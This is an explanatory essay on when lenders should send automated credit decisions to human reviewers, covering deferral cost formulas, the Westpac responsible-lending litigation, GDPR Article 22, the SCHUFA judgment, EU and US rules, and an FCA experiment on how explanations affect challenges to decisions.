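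Australia's consumer credit law sets stricter checks for the smallest loans. In the 2013 version quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020), a lender making a "small amount" loan must consider 90 days of statements from the account that receives the borrower's pay. If the borrower has had two or more other such loans in the past 90 days, the law presumes they could repay only with substantial hardship, unless someone proves otherwise. The size of a loan still matters relative to income, since a $300 loan is unlikely to cause hardship to someone with $2,000 left over each month.

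A familiar profile can be out of date, although a model has more evidence about customers who resemble many earlier ones. The customer with the severance payment may look like thousands of good borrowers because she has ten years of regular salary behind her, but that salary came from a job she no longer has. Even CUInsight's *Rethinking credit decisions at scale*, an article by a company that sells credit software, recommends involving a person when a long-stable customer's balances start to fall. Her job loss is harder to spot because the severance payment makes her balance rise.

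A prediction is confident when the estimated probability of default is close to zero or one. An estimate of 2% can be correct for a customer who repays every advance by automatic debit on payday but falls behind on her electricity bill, even though another advance could leave her worse off.

The remaining definition, that a case is routine if a mistake would be cheap to undo, is better because it concerns the consequences. If a customer can return the money within a week at no cost, a mistaken loan does little damage. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. A customer who needs the money urgently may spend it the same day, and an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never learn of the error. Small losses also add up if mistakes are common. A practical test therefore has to weigh the likelihood and cost of a mistake against the cost of checking.

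### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Engineers who build classifiers have a standard way to make this comparison. They give the software a reject option, which lets it pass a case to a person instead of deciding. Under Chow's rule, the simplest version, the software refers a case when

r × L > c

Here r is the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of a review.

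Suppose a review costs the car repair lender $15. Approving someone who defaults costs it $600, so it should refer any approved applicant whose risk of default is above 15 ÷ 600, or 2.5%. Rejecting someone who would have repaid costs it only the $80 fee, so it should refer a rejected applicant if the chance of repayment is above 15 ÷ 80, or 18.75%. Since the lender rejects people with a risk of default as low as 12%, who have an 88% chance of repaying, it would refer nearly everyone.

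The result is absurd because this version of the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. No reviewer knows who will repay, and Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a person deciding a loan cannot see the future any better than the model can.

Learning to defer is a later approach that allows for the reviewer's mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The software learns when to use its own prediction and when to pass the case to an expert, and consulting the expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In terms of a loan, the lender should refer a case when

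r × L > c + expected loss from the reviewer's decision

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, write the last term out for a reviewer who is right with probability a. If p is the risk of default, the reviewer's expected loss on the car repair loan is

(1 − a) × (p × 600 + (1 − p) × 80)

The warehouse worker has a 9% risk of default, so approving her automatically has an expected loss of $54 (0.09 × 600). If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the review and the reviewer's mistakes cost about $28, so the lender should refer her. That cost rises to about $66 if the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, and the lender should then leave the decision to the software.

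A lender has to learn how good its reviewers are before it can use this formula. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), most research in the field assumes this information is already available, although collecting it costs money. A lender would also have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted.

Yu and colleagues tested several referral rules on a problem far from lending, predicting the days when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each review, 3 to each false alarm and 100 to each missed warm day. A detailed model of the predictor's errors ranked them slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did. But Chow's rule had a lower average penalty, 0.416 a day against 0.567 for the detailed model. It referred 31% of days, while the detailed model referred 44%. Another rule sent three-quarters of the days to reviewers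 and caught 93% of the errors, but its penalty was about twice that of an automatic rule with no reviewers.

The researchers also added a check for unfamiliar data, because a model of errors may wrongly predict a low risk in conditions missing from its training data. At ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. It can't detect when familiar data change in meaning, which is the problem with severance pay. The study used hypothetical costs and reviewers, so it is evidence about how referral rules behave, not about loans. Still, it gives a lender reason to try the simple rule first.

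### Adding the borrower's loss

The formulas above count only the lender's money. To include the borrower, let m be the chance that the model has misread her, s the share of misreadings that a reviewer catches, and H the harm to a borrower whom nobody catches. Review is then worth its cost when

m × s × H > c

In the $500 example, H is $380. If a review costs $15 and the reviewer catches half of the misreadings, a review is worth its cost when m exceeds 15 ÷ (0.5 × 380), or 7.9%.

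A lender that considers only its own profit would never pay for this review, because it earns $100 from each borrower it misreads. Referring cases based on default risk would not help either, because that picks out customers who may cost the lender money, while some of the customers who most need a check are profitable.

Reviewers also stop good offers. If they wrongly stop a share f of the offers to borrowers whom the model read correctly, each of those borrowers loses a gain of $45, and the condition becomes

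m × s × H > c + (1 − m) × f × 45

The second column of the table shows the misreading rate at which review becomes worthwhile on this basis. The third shows the rate after also counting the lender's earnings, which are $75 on a correctly read borrower and $100 on a misread one.

| Good offers wrongly stopped | Counting the borrower's gains and losses | Counting the lender's earnings too |
| --- | --- | --- |
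| None | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 12.1% | 23.8% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 29.0% |

Review also has to be better than not sending the offer. If the reviewer never stops a good offer, and the lender's earnings don't count, a reviewed offer is worth an average of 45 × (1 − m) − 190 × m − 15. This falls below zero once m exceeds 12.8%, so review is the best choice only between 7.9% and 12.8%. The lender should send the offer automatically below that range and not send it above. If reviewers wrongly stop 10% of good offers, the range shrinks to between 10.0% and 11.1%. If they stop more than about 13%, review is never the best choice.

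Review is the best choice over a much wider range if reviewers are good at finding misreadings. If a reviewer catches 90% of them and stops no good offers, the range runs from 4.4% to about 36%. So whether the lender should involve a person depends heavily on what that person can find out in half an hour.

Sometimes a single fact would be enough. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that can buy an account history or a report on a customer's device before judging whether a payment is fraudulent. The extra information is worth buying only if the gain in accuracy covers the fee, and the bank has to decide before seeing it. Suppose a $2 payroll check would reveal 80% of job losses. If job loss were the only cause of misreading, the check would be worth buying once m exceeded 0.7%, far below the level needed to justify a $15 review.

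A loan officer who learns that an applicant's job has ended could record this and have the model recalculate the risk. That would keep the officer from adjusting the original score too little in response to the bad news. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that learning to defer can be second-best because it hands each case either to the model or to the expert and never combines their information. In its example, a doctor who has heard a patient's history could add it to the model's data instead of making a separate prediction.

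### Fifty reviewers

Suppose a lender decides 10,000 cases a day and refers 8% of them to human reviewers. At 30 minutes each, those 800 reviews take 400 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, the lender needs 67 reviewers. At $15 a review, the work costs $12,000 a day.

Whether the reviews are worth their cost depends on which 800 customers the lender refers. If the model is wrong about 20% of them, reviewers who catch half of the errors prevent 80 bad loans a day and $30,400 of harm. If it is wrong about only 5%, the same reviewers prevent 20 bad loans and $7,600 of harm, so the reviews cost more than they save. Yu and colleagues show that a lender with a fixed number of reviewers should refer the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't necessarily those with the least certain predictions.

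The same $15 also matters much more on some loans than on others. Suppose the lender charges a flat fee of 10%, has a default rate of 5%, and recovers nothing from defaulters.

| | $300 loan | $20,000 loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | $30 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit before review | $13.50 | $900 |
| Review cost as a share of that profit | 111% | 1.7% |

Reviewing every $300 loan would turn the lender's profit into a loss. Reviewing 8% of them would cost an average of $1.20 across all loans, or about 9% of the profit, which is a bearable expense. Lenders therefore have a good commercial reason to treat most small loans as routine, but that reason is the cost of review, and it would apply equally if the mistakes were serious.

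Fixed staffing also creates queues. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that can accept a language model's answer or send the question to a busy expert. When the penalty for waiting rose, the system referred fewer questions, leaving it about 11,000 expert judgments to learn from, down from about 25,000. When the penalty for review exceeded the penalty for a wrong answer, it stopped consulting the expert. A lender that managed its queue this way might send an application to a reviewer in a quiet week and let the model decide an identical one in a busy week. It would also learn less about its model's mistakes.

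### Who waits for a person

Referral rules can affect some groups of customers much more than others. Suppose 9,000 of the lender's 10,000 daily cases come from a group with plenty of data and 1,000 from a group with less. If the model's predictions are too uncertain for an automated decision in 6% of the first group's cases and 26% of the second's, 540 and 260 cases are referred to staff. The overall referral rate is still 8%, but a customer in the smaller group is more than four times as likely to have to wait. A wait can be useful, as the delayed loans in Mexico suggest, but it is a burden for someone who needs the loan to fix a car by morning.

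Referring uncertain cases to people doesn't necessarily make the remaining automatic decisions fairer. Sargeant and colleagues cite research on selective classification, in which a model decides only the cases it is confident about. This approach can widen gaps in accuracy between groups and even make decisions less accurate for the group the model already served worst. Suppose the software sometimes confidently records no salary for customers whose employers pay them in round sums. Among 100 such customers, it is confident about 80 and gets 24 of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets four wrong. Its error rate for the group is 28%, but once the lender refers the 20 uncertain cases, the error rate on the automatic decisions rises to 30%.

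*Unequal Uncertainty* is mainly a legal analysis, with consumer credit as one of its two case studies. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the predicted default risk is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. This measure is awkward for a lender because it can miss the closest decisions. A threshold of 0.9 would flag applicants with a default risk of about 32% to 68%, all of whom the car repair lender would reject anyway. It would not flag an applicant at the lender's 11.8% cutoff, where the decision is closest but entropy is 0.52. Sargeant and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open, so a lender could adapt their argument to a range around its own cutoff.

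Two ways to handle an uncertain prediction are selective abstention and selective friction. With selective abstention, the system hides the prediction and the loan officer decides without it. With selective friction, the officer sees the prediction along with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty.

| Model's uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
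| High risk | Refuses the loan | The officer may have followed a biased prediction despite the flag |
| Low risk | Refuses the loan | The officer may know something new, or may be prejudiced or wary of any flagged case |
| Low risk | Grants the loan | The officer may have confirmed the prediction or simply accepted it; a wrong approval does its harm later |
| High risk | Grants the loan | The officer may have supplied facts about someone whom the model knew too little about |

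Sargeant and colleagues find the second outcome the most troubling, because without the officer the applicant would have received the loan. The fourth is most likely to help people from groups with little data, but they doubt it happens often. They cite research by Angelova and others in which most overrides were no better than random or favored people who already had an advantage. They describe this as evidence about lenders, but the research appears to concern judges' bail decisions, so it is weak evidence about loan officers.

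Sargeant and colleagues base their legal argument on the ban on indirect discrimination in Britain's Equality Act 2010. A lender can defend a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Selective abstention sends some groups more often into a slower and less consistent process, and it discards a prediction that may still be useful. A lender could try to justify this as a way to reduce errors, but would have to explain why it hadn't instead recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups, or used selective friction. Sargeant and colleagues think friction is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the prediction.

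This advantage mostly disappears in instant lending. Under the article's assumptions, a person decides every case, with or without the model's help. When software decides 92% of cases in seconds, nobody sees a yellow flag until the lender refers the case to a reviewer, so flagged customers still end up on a separate, slower track. Friction then determines only whether the reviewer sees the score.

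Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that it is also uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. In *State v Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing if the report containing it carried five written warnings. Critics cited in the article argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more skeptical, partly because of anchoring. A reviewer given a flagged credit score could have the same difficulty.

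### The Westpac home loans

A model's uncertainty can trigger a referral, but many lenders use fixed rules, and a choice within one rule can determine who gets checked. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, is the best-documented example. Its automated system applied more than 200 rules to each home loan application and could conditionally approve it, decline it or refer it to a credit officer. Between December 2011 and March 2015, Westpac made 261,987 loans that the system had approved without a referral, although other checks, such as valuing the property and verifying income, came afterwards.

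One rule tested whether the customer could afford the loan by calculating

monthly surplus = income − (repayments + other commitments + living expenses + buffer)

Westpac asked customers about their living expenses but here used a benchmark instead, the Household Expenditure Measure, which combines median spending on basics such as food with a low estimate of discretionary spending. The benchmark varied with location, marital status and number of dependants, but not with income. A different rule used the customers' own figures and referred anyone whose declared living expenses exceeded 70% of income.

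A customer could pass both rules and still be short of money. Suppose she earns $8,000 a month, her repayments and other commitments come to $4,500, and the buffer is $200. With a benchmark of $2,800 for her spending, she has a surplus of $500. If she actually spends $4,000, she has a shortfall of $700, which would have triggered the first rule had it used her actual spending. She also passes the second rule, because $4,000 is only 50% of her income and the rule doesn't count repayments on the new loan.

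The figures for the real loans come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2018). In 211,937 cases, customers declared expenses below the benchmark, so the benchmark made the test stricter. This may mean customers understate their spending, which is a fair argument against relying on their answers alone. Another 50,050 declared expenses above the benchmark. Using the declared figure would have made no difference for 45,009 of them and would have sent the other 5,041, about 2% of the total, to a person. Westpac could have referred these 5,041 customers by keeping the benchmark as a minimum and using the declared figure whenever it was higher.

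ASIC, the regulator, sued Westpac in 2017, and the two sides agreed to a penalty of A$35 million. Westpac accepted that it should have used declared expenses in some cases, but did not admit that any loan was unsuitable. In November 2018, Justice Perram refused to approve the settlement. The parties disagreed about what the law required, so they couldn't tell him whether Westpac had broken it 5,041 or 261,987 times. He also didn't know what credit officers would have decided about the 5,041 loans, or whether any of those borrowers had been harmed.

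ASIC (2019) called the case a test of the law. It went to trial, and Perram dismissed it in August 2019. He held that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" as long as it doesn't make unsuitable loans. Hlider and Standen (2019), in *ASIC's responsible lending test case failed (but it's still a live issue)?*, quote his best-known illustration, in which a borrower who eats Wagyu beef and drinks fine shiraz every day can live more cheaply if he wants the house. His current spending therefore doesn't show what he could afford.

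On appeal in 2020, the Federal Court of Australia ruled for Westpac by two judges to one. Justices Gleeson and Lee held that the law requires a lender to make reasonable inquiries and assess whether the loan is unsuitable, but leaves the method to the lender. Gleeson added that the 70% rule did take account of declared expenses, because passing it was a positive sign that the customer could repay, though not a conclusive one. All three judges also rejected ASIC's complaint about loans that began with an interest-only period. Westpac had assessed one such borrower on repayments of $6,267 a month, although the loan documents listed them as $7,709 once that period ended.

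Justice Middleton dissented on living expenses. He argued that the law requires a loan to be more than an acceptable credit risk, and that a bank may be able to judge its own risk by comparing a customer's income with a statistical benchmark, but not whether the loan suits that customer. In his view, the 70% rule only triggered the referral of some people to a credit officer. He accepted that many borrowers would cut their spending to keep a home, but thought a bank couldn't know whether a particular borrower would do so without looking at her expenses.

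Middleton's reasoning fits the distinction between default and affordability better, but the majority's view became the law. *ASIC concedes to Westpac responsible lending ruling* (Simpkins, 2020) reports that ASIC decided not to appeal to the High Court. The majority also had a practical point in its favor, since ASIC had not identified any unsuitable loans among the 261,987.

That gap in the evidence is hard to fill from referred cases, because the rules already treat them as doubtful. A lender can find out what its rules miss by having people review a random sample of the cases that pass. In the staffing example, 1% of the 9,200 unreferred cases would be 92 a day, or 46 hours of work, which would take about six more reviewers. If the model had misread 2% of these customers, the sample would include about 37 of them over 20 working days. Reviewers who caught half would find 18 or 19, so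 the lender would have to roughly double that count to estimate how many were in the sample.

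## When human involvement in a credit decision is real

A lender that refers a case to a person still has to make sure that person can change the outcome. Suppose the car repair lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12%, just above the cutoff, and refers her case. The reviewer sees the score, a recommendation to refuse and two buttons, and has 40 seconds before the next case. He has no information that the software lacked, so he will almost always follow the recommendation.

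Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision for a good reason. This depends on five conditions, and a review can become a formality if any is missing.

| Condition | What the reviewer would need in this case |
| --- | --- |
| Information beyond the score | The bank records behind the estimate, and a way to contact the applicant |
| Time | Long enough to read the records and make a call |
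| Competence | An understanding of what the model measures and where it tends to go wrong |
| Authority | The power to approve or refuse against the recommendation |
| No penalty for departing from the model | Pay and appraisals that don't punish a reasonable override |

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the reviewer phones the applicant, learns that she has just started a better-paid job, and estimates her risk of default at 5%. Approving the loan would earn the lender an average of $46 (0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 600). But if the reviewer loses a $1,000 bonus whenever someone he approved against the recommendation defaults, and gains nothing when they repay, approving her costs him an average of $50. He will probably refuse her even though he has the authority to approve the loan.

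A lender can't remove all consequences for reviewers, because the loan officers in Zhejiang were too lenient toward people from their home province. But it can judge reviewers on all their decisions together, so that a default counts no more against a reviewer who overrode the model than against one who followed it.

### Who does what in a German loan decision

The best description of how lenders involve people is *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a German study based on interviews with 19 experts about consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Ten worked for lenders. The others included debt counselors, researchers, and staff of the financial regulator and of SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau.

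The lenders' software combines the bank's own data with a bureau score and shows a traffic light. Green means approve, red means reject, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. Interviewees said the software follows fixed rules based on management's instructions and doesn't use machine learning.

| Person | Part in the decision | Influence on a single application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Decides the rules behind the traffic light | Indirect, through rules that apply to everyone |
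| Front-desk advisor | Helps the customer enter data and passes on unusual cases | Mostly advisory |
| Risk analyst | Reviews the yellow cases | Decides the case, largely independently of the software |
| Auditor | Checks products and processes | Usually none |
| Applicant | Supplies the data, sometimes without help | Limited to what the form allows |

One credit risk expert told the researchers that people ultimately make the decisions. This seems true of the yellow cases, but much less so of the others. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), where most of the researchers work, explains that front-desk staff have no authority when the data are clear. A customer may therefore spend an hour with an advisor who can't overturn a red rating.

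Staff can sometimes take a case out of the automated process. An advisor described a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system recorded no current income and would have rejected him. He looked worse off than he was, whereas severance pay made the borrower in the earlier example look better off, but a short conversation could settle either case. In another case, a colleague agreed to process a mortgage by hand for parents on parental leave.

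Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and consider it a separate role from correcting the software's mistakes. It depends on someone noticing that the form doesn't fit the applicant's situation. Online forms often have no free-text field, so an applicant may be unable to describe an unusual situation, and if no advisor is involved, nobody else will notice it.

The interviews also show how competence can fall short. Even some staff who worked closely with the rule-based software called it AI, and some experts overestimated what it could do. An employee who thinks the software has learned from thousands of similar customers may assume it has already accounted for severance pay.

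Experience doesn't always help either. One advisor described colleagues who refused a promising business customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted.

The researchers didn't count how many applications were marked yellow or check whether the analysts' decisions were right. Their interviewees also came from a sector that still employs many people. At an app that lends $100 in seconds, the manager and the applicant may be the only people listed in the table who take part.

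### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

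The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in Article 22. A lender can have an employee confirm each result and then claim that a person made the decision. Züger and colleagues note that Article 22 has led companies to add people as a formality.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

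The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman probably couldn't have got an explanation from either company. The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but probably couldn't explain the score.

Züger and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a decision is still automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. This goes slightly beyond the ruling, which was about the bureau's score and didn't specify how much work a loan officer must do. But the Court looked at what determined the outcome, and that approach would make it hard to defend the reviewer who has 40 seconds and two buttons.

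Article 22 has not changed since then, but the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In Vorniceanu's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned that automation could become "necessary" just because a company had designed its service around it. For instance, a lender that promises a decision in ten seconds could argue that no person could work that fast.

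Member states seem to have rejected this part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) and *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026) list several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The law firm's November 24 summary says negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its position.

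### What a lender has to explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the lender reached it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice considered in February 2025 what a company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the company had used and how. A company may be able to meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complicated formula. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation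 against the company's interest in secrecy.

For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if her monthly income had been $2,500 instead of $2,300. If she earns $2,500, she knows what to dispute. If the $2,300 is correct but the model doesn't account for a pay rise that starts next week, the explanation helps only if she realizes the pay rise matters and has a way to tell someone.

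The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since November 20, 2026, gives her that opportunity. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because a lender can't avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. It should also cover the German traffic lights, whether or not anyone calls them AI.

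The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision. She can also state her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must inform the applicant without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her so and explain her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

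The two paragraphs don't specify how long a review should take, what the reviewer should see or whether the reviewer must be independent of the first decision. A lender might try to comply by having an employee look at the same score again. But Article 18 also requires relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income and expenses, so a review that ignored the consumer's evidence of a pay rise would be hard to defend. Much will depend on how national regulators and courts interpret "review".

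### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the conditions of a reviewer's work. It classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

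These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that the Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems in this category. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* confirms that the EU adopted the AI part of the package on June 29, 2026. Lenders therefore have to offer a review on request about a year before they have to meet the AI Act's oversight standards.

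Under Article 14, the provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this duty falls on only one of the two companies that can cause the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the lender, which doesn't have this duty, controls the workload, the training and the consequences of a mistake.

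Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will try to meet the awareness duty just by posting a notice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests this could achieve little, since the bankers followed a discriminatory model even after a warning. The two lawyers want the duty to require measures that reduce automation bias. They also warn that reviewers who learn to distrust the software may reject good recommendations. The Act mentions automation bias but not excessive distrust, so providers may have more reason to encourage doubt than accuracy.

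Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the model, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which in lending is often unclear even after the loan has ended. A long record of decisions may show a pattern of over-reliance that a single decision can't prove.

The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which may include many of the German traffic lights. A bureau's score that feeds into them could still be covered if the bureau builds it with machine learning.

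### Rules in the UK and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and when judging this, companies must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling the person. A lender no longer needs one of the EU's three justifications to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must, however, inform the customer and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

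US federal law entitles applicants to the reasons for a credit refusal but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider the loan. The lender must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application, with its specific reasons or an offer to provide them. If it used a credit report, it must also name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors, which allows her to have a wrong debt removed from her file.

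California's privacy regulations define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyze it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This definition covers three of the five conditions and leaves out time and penalties. From January 1, 2027, a business that makes significant decisions without such a reviewer must generally let consumers opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what lenders know about their borrowers.

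Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered high-risk AI that was a substantial factor in an important decision, including one about a loan. It gave people who received an unfavorable decision the right to learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025, amid proposals to rewrite the law, the legislature delayed its start to June 30, 2026. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how a state might design these rights than as a guide to Colorado lenders' current duties.

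| Rules | When they apply | Explanation | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing | Yes, through the GDPR's right of access | On request |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any automated processing in the assessment | On request | On request |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | On request |
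| US adverse-action rules | Refusal and some other unfavorable decisions | Specific reasons | No general right |
| California, from 2027 | Significant decision without human involvement, if the data are not exempt | On request | Opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Unfavorable decision in which AI was a substantial factor | Main reasons | Appeal, if technically feasible |

### A reviewer who agrees 98% of the time

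Under several of these rules, a lender has an interest in showing that its reviewers really make the decisions. The easiest figure to collect is how often they agree with the software, but that figure alone is weak evidence.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the model does not show how well he reviews. Suppose he checks 1,000 ordinary applications and overrides the model's recommendation in 20, which gives an agreement rate of 98%. If the model was wrong in exactly those 20 cases, he caught every mistake. If he had instead picked 20 applications to override at random, he would most likely have caught none of the mistakes, and probably no more than one.

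A high agreement rate is much more suspicious when the lender refers only doubtful cases than when reviewers see a random sample of all applications. In the earlier staffing example, the model was wrong in 20% of the cases it referred, or 200 in every 1,000. A reviewer who departs from the recommendation in only 20 of those 1,000 cases can have caught at most 10% of the errors.

To find out what the reviewer contributes, a lender could mix 100 old applications with known mistakes into his normal work. If he catches 70 of them, his 98% agreement with the model on the rest probably reflects a good model, but if he catches only five, he is probably approving whatever he sees. The test covers only mistakes he could find in the file, since he can't phone the applicants in old cases. The lender would also need to record how long he spends on each case and whether he opens anything besides the score.

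A reviewer who catches only five errors may not be at fault. If he has 40 seconds per case, nobody could do much better, and the lender should change the job before replacing him.

### Bought scores and people who only set the threshold

When a lender buys its score from a bureau, the bureau and the lender each have part of what a reviewer needs. The bureau can explain the score and correct a wrong entry, but only the lender can grant the loan. The lender's reviewer may see only a three-digit number, and a reviewer with no other information fails the first condition, however much authority he has.

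Since the SCHUFA judgment, how strongly the lender relies on the score also matters. One way to measure this is to compare similar applicants just above and just below a score cutoff. If the lender refuses 10% of those just above it and 95% of those just below it, the score effectively determines the decision. If it refuses 25% and 30% of those groups, the score is one consideration among several. The Court didn't set a percentage, so cases in between will remain open to dispute.

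The Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to provide the explanation and the review no matter who calculated the score. A sensible lender would require the bureau, by contract, to supply the data and main factors behind each score. Without them, the reviewer can only confirm that the score was below the cutoff, which the applicant already knows.

A person who only sets the threshold has much more power than any reviewer. If a manager lowers the car repair lender's cutoff from 11.8% to 10%, and 600 of the next 10,000 applicants fall between the two figures, she has refused 600 people with one decision. But she hasn't seen their applications, so she can't know if one of them has just found a better job.

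Züger and colleagues would count the manager who chose the rules as a human in the loop, because they include anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage. That definition is useful for working out who is responsible for a lending policy. But Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about their own cases, so the manager's involvement shouldn't count for that purpose. Otherwise, no decision would be fully automated, since somebody always chooses the rules.

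### When an explanation makes errors harder to spot

A review on request also depends on the applicant suspecting a mistake. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people spot mistakes. They showed 8,860 adults five invented credit applications, asked them to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each, and paid them for correct answers.

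Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it refused someone only because of past debt collection, ignoring an income of £180,000 and light use of credit. In the third, it didn't consider an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest gave all the data available to the algorithm, the source of each item and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. The second showed only the factors the algorithm considered and how much each mattered. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule to the third. The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly.

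| Decision | Data only | Combination | Combination with the exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based too heavily on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Overall, participants who saw only the data were right 82% of the time. The other explanations lowered accuracy by three to seven percentage points but made people more confident. With the data alone, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the other explanations raised that share by four to six points.

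Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether it followed its rule and distracts them from asking whether the rule makes sense. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the results. The extra information slightly helped people notice wrong data, which they could check, but made them do worse when they had to use their own judgment. Of the people who saw only the data, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so they weren't just challenging every refusal.

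Real applicants might do better because they know their own circumstances, or worse because nobody pays them to look for errors. The "correct" answers came from a simplified model of default that the researchers built from credit files, so a real lender might have refused some of these people for other reasons. The experiment also didn't test the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, which tells people how different data would have changed the result.

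The experiment still raises a problem for the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles consumers to an explanation of the logic behind a credit decision. A lender could comply fully and still make a wrongly refused applicant less likely to object. It might help to show the applicant her data and ask what is wrong or missing before explaining the logic. The lender would have to test this with its own customers, because the experiment shows that their confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an explanation works.

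### Borrowers who have no reason to complain

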